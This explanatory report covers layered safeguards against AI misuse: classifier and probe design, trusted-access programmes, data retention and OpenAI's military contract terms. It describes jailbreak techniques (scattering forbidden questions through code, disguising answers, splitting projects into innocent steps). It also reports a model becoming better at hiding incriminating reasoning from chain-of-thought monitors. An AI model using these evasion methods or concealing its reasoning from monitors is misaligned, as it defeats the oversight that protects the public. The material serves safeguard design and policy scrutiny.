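# Layered safety in AI deployment: safety stacks, embedded safety researchers and cloud-only delivery

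## What layered deployment means and what would count as reducing misuse

Layered deployment means guarding an AI model against misuse with several protections at once, so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced an arrangement with three such layers in *Our agreement with the Department of War* on 28 February 2026. The US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) would get OpenAI's models for classified work, but the models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would run a "safety stack" around them, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay "in the loop".

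Misuse covers both serious harm that a person or organisation does with a model's help and any use that breaks limits the user agreed to. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop misuse.

### The three layers and how they hang together

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and code to making images. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it and train it further.

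Deployment methods differ in where the model's weights are stored. Under cloud-only delivery, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send requests and receive answers over a network. A model delivered this way is called "hosted". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Edge deployment puts the weights on a device in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle, where the model can work without a connection.

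The safety stack is the set of technical safeguards that a developer runs around a deployed model, including the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. Many of the others are classifiers, which are smaller models or probes that score whether an input, an output or the model's internal state shows prohibited use. A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it fails to stop, and a false positive is a legitimate request that it blocks or flags. Users who want to get past the stack look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model into giving help it should refuse. The most useful kind for them is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology.

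The third layer is human. An embedded safety researcher is a safety specialist on the developer's payroll who works inside a customer's deployment.

These layers are not interchangeable, because a developer can only run safeguards on machines it can access. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, separates controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) from controls on modification and reproduction, and points out that the first kind achieves little without the second. If users hold the weights, they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that anyone with access to an open-weight model can trivially disable the filters that ship with it, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to switch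 off their safeguards. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous material before release, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples undid the unlearning.

A developer has more control over a model that runs on its own servers. The developer can monitor how people use the model, cap the number of queries, give customers different levels of access, ban rule-breakers, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane also lists technical ways to protect a model on someone else's hardware, such as encrypting the weights and making the network so sensitive to changes that tampering ruins it. But he calls local control an uphill struggle, and recommends work on it mainly because some systems, such as autonomous vehicles, cannot count on a connection.

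The safety stack depends on cloud delivery, but cloud delivery alone doesn't stop misuse, because a hosted model with no refusals or filters will help anyone with a login. Calling a deployment "cloud" also doesn't specify who can see what happens on the servers, which matters if they are inside a customer's secure network. An embedded researcher who can't see requests, answers or classifier alerts knows little beyond what the customer's staff choose to pass on.

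### Trenches, reactors and cheese

Specialists call the use of several safeguards, each covering for the others, defence in depth. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of linked trenches so that an enemy could not break through in one push. The engineers of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the idea. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its crew. The phrase itself seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, and Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

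*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, applies the idea to nuclear plants in five levels: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it when it happens, containing the accidents that designers foresaw, managing severe ones, and responding to emergencies outside the plant. The group called the independence of the levels a key element. It singled out fire, flood and earthquake because one such event can disable several levels together, and it warned that having several layers does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. These points apply fairly directly to AI. A universal jailbreak, like a flood, can defeat several layers at once by fooling both the model and the classifier guarding it.

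The best-known picture of layered safety is the Swiss cheese model, which came from the psychologist James Reason. Each safety barrier is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the "Swiss Cheese Model" and Its Application to Patient Safety*, trace the theory behind the model to Reason's book *Human Error*, which attributes most accidents in complex systems to safety barriers that broke down or were never there. Bengio and colleagues drew the AI version in their 2025 update, with slices for training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and, finally, society's capacity to absorb harm.

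But the picture fits misuse badly in one respect, because misuse is deliberate. In Reason's model, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains it, the holes open and close at random, and the emphasis is on chance "as opposed to deliberate action". A person who wants an AI model's help with an attack looks for the holes, returns the next day with another prompt, and can post whatever worked for others to copy. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten tries still got past safeguards about half the time.

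### From staged release to structured access

Two further ideas came from AI developers. The first was to release a model in stages, using the time between releases as a safeguard. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI used the interval to give four outside research groups access to study risks and to watch online forums for signs of misuse. It found talk of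 misuse but little sign that people acted on it.

Staged release delays access to a model's weights, but the developer loses control over them once they are released. The delay also depends on the weights staying private until the planned date. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 before a planned release of the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), they leaked after 12 days. Other researchers had also replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the larger versions.

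The second idea was Shevlane's "structured access". He said explicitly that GPT-2 was not an example of it, since OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish and when. He argued that software is both information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool for certain purposes while keeping the information. Publishing part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could do everything, so the restriction could not allow only the good uses. Shevlane's early example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own interface, with rules on use and the ability to cut off users who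 broke them. OpenAI's 2026 formula descends directly from this approach and adds embedded safety researchers.

### Who has to be stopped

How well a layer works depends on who is trying to get past it. Solaiman and colleagues sorted GPT-2's possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, some of them just curious; people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool; and well-resourced groups with a long-term agenda, typically backed by a state. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a finer, five-step scale for cyberattackers that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

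Curious novices are the easiest to stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A few refusals and a banned account may be enough to stop such a person. A criminal who expects a profit has reason to persist and may buy a working jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks themselves once the price falls within a novice's means. State-backed groups can bypass the safeguards altogether by stealing the model's weights or training a copy on a hosted model's answers. They are also the hardest to observe, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that their forum monitoring could not rule out work by such groups.

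A legitimate customer that exceeds agreed limits poses a different problem, which most of the technical literature on misuse was not written to address. Identity checks don't help, because the developer already knows who the customer is. The customer may not need a jailbreak either. If it asks for the movements of forty named people to be compiled, a classifier cannot distinguish a request about foreign officers from one about domestic protesters, and the developer and customer may disagree in good faith about what the limit forbids. A defence ministry may also control the building, the network, the clearances the developer's staff need to enter, and the secrecy rules on what they can tell outsiders. The usual sanction is to ban the account, which here would mean terminating a government contract. OpenAI says it could do that, but it is a much more serious step than blocking a stranger, and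 a company will take longer to decide on it.

### Attempts, successes and harm

Attempts at misuse, successful attempts and harm are easy to confuse. An attempt occurs when someone tries to get prohibited help from a model, and it succeeds if the model gives that help. Harm is the resulting damage in the world, such as stolen money, disabled systems, or people hurt or unlawfully watched. Safeguards are meant to reduce harm by deterring people from making attempts or by blocking the attempts they make.

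Getting from one to the next takes a model of the misuser. Murray and colleagues build theirs from four factors: the number of actors, how often each one tries, the chance that a try succeeds, and the damage if it does. Clymer and colleagues write the same structure as a formula for the expected yearly harm,

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here an "attempt" is a project in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The number of attempts per year is $a$, and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend. The risk that an AI model adds is $R$ with the model available minus $R$ without it.

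This formula represents safeguards as lost time. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model could get a hundred useful answers in ten days, and that evading the safeguards for those answers takes another twenty. The novice now needs thirty days to reach the chance of success they would have had after ten. If hardly anyone would persist for thirty days, risk falls a long way even though every safeguard can be beaten. Measuring this delay is more sensible than asking whether a jailbreak exists, since one nearly always does. The paper acknowledges that the formula is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

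A developer's own records give limited evidence of whether safeguards reduce misuse. A rise in blocked requests can mean more misuse or a better classifier. The count leaves out requests that the classifier missed, and there is no record of people whom the safeguards deterred before they typed anything. Harm can in principle be observed, but Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that systematic data on AI-assisted crime remain limited, even though individual cases are well documented. Murray and colleagues object that developers usually test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does, but do not measure the risk itself, and so cannot know how much the safeguards reduce it.

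Even a perfect count of successes on one model would miss displacement, which is a blocked user's move to another model with weaker safeguards. In an invented example, 300 people a year get dangerous help from a hosted model, and a new classifier cuts that to 30. If 200 of the 270 blocked users then get equally good help from an open-weight model, 230 people still get help. The developer would record a 90 per cent fall, although the total number of people getting help fell by only 23 per cent. As Clymer and colleagues apply it, the formula above doesn't account for displacement, because they assume that novices keep putting the same requests to the same model and just spend longer on evasion. Other models affect the result only through the baseline. The easier it already is to do harm without the hosted model, the less that model adds, and the less its safeguards can take away.

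Expected displacement again depends on who is blocked. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the wait for an adequate substitute as random, with a rate $\lambda$ for each group, so that the chance of still lacking one after time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. His baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, which implies that the average wait is a little over a year and about 61 per cent have a substitute within twelve months. For opportunists, who mostly will not look for a substitute, the rate is close to zero and restriction keeps nearly all its effect. These rates are assumptions chosen to show how the model behaves, and nobody has measured them. Commey is also writing about whether to release weights, though a determined user refused by a hosted model will look for a substitute in much the same way.

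The substitute also has to be good enough for the intended misuse. Commey notes that a model that can find software flaws may be no use for carrying out an intrusion, and a user who ends up with a worse tool may do less damage or give up. Criminologists have debated for decades whether blocked crime simply moves elsewhere, and have found that often it does not. Whether the same is true of AI misuse is an open question. No developer can answer it from its own logs, because they don't show what users do after switching to another developer's model or downloading one to run themselves.

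## What developers' documents say a safety stack contains

Most public knowledge of safety stacks comes from the companies that build them. Developers release system cards with their major models, which describe how they tested the model and what safeguards surround it. Their researchers also publish papers on individual safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a whole stack, from the model's training to account bans. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 as the first model it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

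### One request through the stack

A doctoral student and a would-be attacker might both ask Astra, in exactly the same words, why their experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI treats help with such questions as dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate research and weapons work, and restricts it for ordinary users.

Some limits depend on the user's account and are set before the model writes anything. OpenAI sets looser limits for researchers and security specialists it has vetted. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can switch on a stricter refusal boundary that rules out much of the dual-use help other users get. OpenAI trained this boundary into Astra alongside the normal one. The monitors also take in more context for these accounts, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

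A fast classifier then checks only whether the message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the areas where OpenAI runs its heaviest safeguards. The virus question goes on to a slower, more capable monitor, while a question about a tax return would not.

The model itself may also refuse. OpenAI trains Astra on disallowed requests, including ones that other models have rewritten as jailbreaks. It keeps the biology part of this training separate from the training of its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two. This is the independence between levels that the nuclear engineers asked for, although separate training only makes shared mistakes less likely.

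If Astra starts to answer, OpenAI can also check the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. When an activation classifier finds a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen until a second check determines whether the content is harmful, then either resumes the answer or ends it. OpenAI applies this check only to higher-risk uses and has to train a new classifier for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. The slower monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, checks every conversation that the topic classifier passes to it. It is a language model trained to sort responses into threat categories, and the system blocks responses in the high-risk ones.

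OpenAI also monitors Astra's chain of thought, the working text that the model produces before and between its actions. Unlike the other monitors, this one mainly looks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions, such as moving data without permission, rather than for users who openly ask for something harmful. It runs while the model works, and OpenAI accepts that harm can occur before it steps in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. This weakens any safeguard that depends on reading the chain of thought alone.

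After the model answers, OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It looks for repeated attempts to get practical help beyond its limits, and one question about a virus would probably not be enough. OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more strictly, inviting the user to apply for trusted access, removing biology or cyber features, or suspending or banning the account. Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models can tag each request with an identifier for the end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the product's other users.

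Later review can catch a harmful project that a check on single messages would miss because the user has split it into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI lists this tactic among the threats it plans for, together with reusable jailbreaks and the theft of trusted accounts.

The last step is to repair the stack when testers or outsiders report a new jailbreak. OpenAI reproduces the attack, changes the safeguards and adds the attack to a collection that it runs against later models. It also tries systematic variations on old attacks. In its own searches before the Astra launch, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits (working methods of attacking a software flaw), and it added mitigations. Four private testing companies used a special interface that showed them which stage of the stack had blocked each attempt.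 This information, which ordinary attackers don't get, lets testers search for weak points much more methodically.

For biology, OpenAI does not expect every layer to hold every time. It argues that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can create enough friction even if one bad answer gets through. This is the lost-time argument that Clymer and colleagues put into a formula. The argument applies less well to cybersecurity, where one working exploit may be very valuable. In its cyber testing, OpenAI therefore also tracks narrow failures that would help with just one important step of an attack.

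### How a classifier is built

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It begins with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The researchers found that they needed the permitted list to keep the classifier from refusing too much.

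The team then turns these rules into training examples. A language model that has had no refusal training writes requests for every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases the examples or wraps them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Harmless requests from contractors help train the classifier to recognize ordinary use. If a new threat comes up, the team can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for examples from real attackers.

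The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier had the harder job, because users see an answer appear piece by piece and the classifier cannot wait for the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token $t$ for which

$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) > \tau$$

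where $x_{1:t}$ is the answer so far, $y=1$ means that the full answer is harmful, and $\tau$ is the threshold. During training, the classifier pays a penalty for a wrong prediction at every point in the text, which pushes it to recognise a harmful answer early.

Lowering $\tau$ stops more harmful answers but also more legitimate ones. For example, a hypothetical service might handle a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier stops 80 of the harmful requests and blocks 500 legitimate ones. At a lower threshold, it stops 95 and blocks 5,000. The miss rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent, but the classifier also blocks 4,500 more legitimate requests a day. Even at the first threshold, 500 of the 580 blocked requests are legitimate, because harmful requests are so rare. This also explains why OpenAI moves the boundary for suspicious accounts. A request from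 such an account is more likely to be harmful, so a block is less likely to be a mistake.

Developers seem to set classifier thresholds mainly with legitimate users in mind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the next version of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use, and then measured how well they resisted attack at that setting. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false positives, and gave the most weight to false positives on harmless traffic. Better engineering can't settle how to set such weights, because they depend on a judgement about how many frustrated customers are acceptable for each additional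 attack stopped.

### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on little

Attackers found two ways around Anthropic's first design. They scattered a forbidden question through something innocent, such as the functions in computer code, and had the model put it back together. They also had the model disguise its answers, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that they looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but cost about 50 per cent more to run, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

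The team's solution was to run a small classifier on all traffic and the expensive one only on what the small one flagged. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's first version of this two-stage design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on roughly 10 per cent of exchanges to it. If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange ($c_2 = 1$), the two stages together use an average of about 0.43 units, less than half of what running the large classifier on everything would use. The small classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that total, so any further savings had to come from the first stage.

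The researchers used a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The model has already computed these activations to produce its answer, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. For one open-weight model, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses such a probe as its first check. In a trial, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of live traffic on for further checking, which reduces $C$ to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

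To train a probe, researchers label whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful answer may open with the same sentences as a harmless one. If training penalized low harm scores on those sentences, the probe would learn to give harmless text high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not stop an answer.

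The second classifier, which uses more computing power, reads only the exchanges that the first one flags, so it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the first one misses. In the Swiss cheese model, the two checks therefore count as a single slice rather than separate layers that back each other up. Anthropic addresses this by setting the first classifier to flag exchanges very readily. A false alarm at that stage uses some computing time, but the user never notices it because the system sends the exchange to the second classifier without refusing it.

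Using two kinds of classifier helps with the exchanges that reach both. Anthropic combines the two scores for these exchanges with almost equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Apparently, the probe, which uses activations, and a classifier that uses text make somewhat different mistakes.

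OpenAI's two-stage monitor for biology has the same structure but a different first check. In a 2025 description that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the first classifier determined only whether content "is related to biology", and the second judged whether it was dangerous. The OpenAI card for Astra extends this system to chemistry and cybersecurity and puts several topic classifiers in the first stage, some of which read activations. Content flagged by any one of them goes to the second stage. Anthropic's first stage instead checks directly for harmful exchanges. A plausible cover story doesn't change the topic, so a topic filter sends the virus question to the second stage whoever the user claims to be. But it would presumably miss a conversation in code that doesn't look like biology.

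Google DeepMind's design lets a request through if the probe's score is low and treats it as an attack if the score is very high. It calls on a full language model only for scores in between. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, while using the language model on about 8 per cent of cases. They concentrated on cyber misuse, where a request to attack a system looks much like a request to test its defences.

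Long inputs caused the most trouble. A probe that averages its scores over a whole document can miss one harmful paragraph in a hundred harmless pages. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that instead use the highest score from any point or short stretch of the text. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

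### What each developer discloses

Of the three companies' 2026 documents, OpenAI's card covers the most layers: trained refusal, activation classifiers, the two-stage monitor, account review, bans, repair and trusted access. The Anthropic paper is about classifiers, and the Google DeepMind paper is about probes on user inputs. Neither paper is meant to describe a whole stack, so the fact that they don't mention account bans or human review isn't evidence that the companies don't use them.

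OpenAI also withholds details of its safeguards that it thinks could help attackers, and its card summarises the internal report that contains them. It has shown its biological attack scenarios only to selected outside experts. The card does not give the thresholds at which an account goes to review, and it says that enforcement practices differ between products and will change. Anthropic also omits details of its classifiers for security reasons. This is reasonable, because attackers could use a published threshold to work out how far they can go, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards are as strict as described.

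A safety stack with a sound design can also fail because of errors in its implementation. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had correctly flagged it. No description of the design would have revealed this error, which was found because people attacked the running system.

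Developers' documents are good evidence of what a company intended to build, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails. The cards contain test results, but the developer chooses the tests. OpenAI evaluates its misuse monitor on difficult cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators picked out, and synthetic examples. These tests can show whether a new version has become worse, but they don't give a miss rate for real attackers, because the attackers' unnoticed conversations aren't in the test set. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the lack of real-world evidence to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

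### Trusted access

A classifier can't distinguish a defender from an attacker if both ask for the same exploit, so trusted access relies on checking the person. OpenAI's programme for security specialists (Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak) lets organisations apply on behalf of their teams, while individuals verify their identity and request access. Individual members must also switch on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue, the looser setting. Without it, they have the same limits as everyone else.

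In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under its standard limits and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. For red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Astra completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests outside the programme's intended scope, it fully completed 3.5 per cent even under Daybreak Blue. Monitoring continues for trusted users, and the highest-risk kinds of help stay blocked.

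OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most advanced cyber features for a smaller group of "alpha testers" and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the alpha testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. In an earlier announcement about the programme, OpenAI listed supporters such as Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. It had also given a previous model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and British governments' AI testing bodies to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

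Users outside the programme cannot use Astra to run large-scale automated searches for software flaws or to chain exploits. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to security.

OpenAI admits only organisations to its biology programme. It looks at the institution, the proposed use and the accountability arrangements before allowing more dual-use help.

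Identity checks work best against people who have something to lose or who can't pass them. They do less against an insider at an approved company. A stolen Daybreak account gives a thief most of what the standard limits were meant to withhold, so the account-security rule is itself a safeguard. The completion figures measure how much help OpenAI lets trusted users have, not how many of those users misuse it.

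### Customers who leave no records

Some business customers, such as hospitals or law firms, have good reason to want an agreement that the developer will not keep their prompts and answers, which OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention. Real-time classifiers can still protect these deployments because they check the text as it passes through. But investigators can't go back over conversations that nobody stored, and later review is meant to find misuse such as harmful projects split into innocent steps.

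OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour shows part of this problem. Because the company keeps its data-retention promises when it runs the monitor, it can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. Some requests also arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The system still checks each of these requests but can't link them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. An investigator looking for misuse would face the same obstacle, although the card's section on account enforcement doesn't explain how OpenAI reviews customers with no retained data.

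Each possible compromise loses some information. A developer could keep the classifier scores and delete the text, but a reviewer would then see only that an account had triggered many alarms, with no exchanges to read. It could instead keep only the flagged exchanges, but it would then have no record of the cases the classifier missed among these customers and couldn't use them to improve it.

### Safeguards without numbers

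Besides system cards, the large developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out in advance how they will manage catastrophic risks. These frameworks would be the natural place to state how well a safeguard has to work. For example, a developer might commit that once a model can guide a novice through a certain laboratory task, its classifiers must miss fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests on an agreed test.

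Developers rarely promise a measurable target for a safeguard, such as a maximum miss rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. A safeguard's target has to follow from the amount of risk a company will tolerate, so a framework that leaves the tolerance vague gives little basis for setting a target. The companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them beforehand.

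The comparison is demanding because nuclear power and aviation have had decades to work out their standards, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also graded what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to. But a company that adopted the best existing practice from each of its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so the industry could close much of the gap.

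Vague wording has started to matter legally. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, but an agreed test could show whether it had met a promised miss rate.

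## What the military contracts say about the layers

Contracts are a more promising place to look for enforceable safeguards than safety frameworks, provided that outsiders can read them, because a contract also binds the customer while a framework binds only the company that wrote it. In July 2025 the US military signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototype AI tools. OpenAI extended its contract to classified networks on 27 February 2026, in a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The next day OpenAI published its description of the layers and a few paragraphs of the contract, but not the whole text.

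### Red lines and contract terms

OpenAI named three "red lines" for its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The safety stack, cloud-only delivery, the cleared staff and the contract are meant to enforce these limits.

The published contract text is looser than the red lines. It lets the Department of War use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow mostly restate what law and policy already require. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the clause only bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds no requirement of its own. In a letter to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the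 Department from using lethal autonomous weapons. She also asked how the Department decides what counts as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that its own directive calls for. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it covers only those that already need a human's approval. For weapons, OpenAI also relies on cloud-only delivery, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, which the agreement doesn't cover.

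The Department could also change its policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a looser rule next year would not loosen the contract. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of one directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The years attached to the surveillance statutes are only part of their names. The text also refers to "applicable law", which a government lawyer could read as the law in force on the day of use. Another clause in the contract may settle this.

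The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording that said the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence applies this to deliberate tracking with personal data bought commercially. This is an improvement because, according to Warren, the Department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans. But "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not protect Americans whose data turns up in a search aimed at someone else, and Warren asked whether the Department's agreements allow such incidental surveillance. OpenAI also reported a promise that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services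 without a new agreement. Neither of the two sentences it quoted from the contract contains that promise, so its legal form is unclear.

Terms like these also depend on facts that a classifier can't determine from a request, such as whether a court approved the tracking, whether the Department bought the data, or whether the analyst meant to include Americans. OpenAI could have the classifier block all requests to track named people, but that would also block some that the contract permits. If OpenAI allows these requests, it relies on the Department to follow the law, and the technical layer adds little protection.

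### Control of the safety stack

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and will not deploy its models without one. The contract terms it published cover what the Department may do with the system. None gives OpenAI control of the stack or requires the Department to accept a block on a request that the Department considers lawful.

The missing clause could be in a part of the contract that the public can't read. The Intercept sued for the military's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. That section may cover the control that OpenAI describes or something else, such as the Department's own supervision of the system. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI,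 but this means little because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks. The released text supports one part of OpenAI's description, since it provides for company engineers to work inside military commands.

OpenAI's own account is the only public evidence that it controls the safety stack. It carries some weight, because the Department knows what the contract contains and could contradict a false account. But a short public summary could easily leave out conditions on OpenAI's discretion, such as a duty to get the Department's approval before changing a classifier.

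### Checking requests on a classified network

OpenAI also says that its deployment will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, because it will run and update the classifiers itself. If a military analyst asked the model to compile the movements of forty named people, OpenAI's software or staff would have to be able to read the request. If a classifier flagged it, the flag would have to reach someone outside the analyst's chain of command. If the classifier missed it, OpenAI would need permission to install a corrected version. And if the Department insisted that the request was lawful, the two sides would need a way to settle the dispute without ending the contract.

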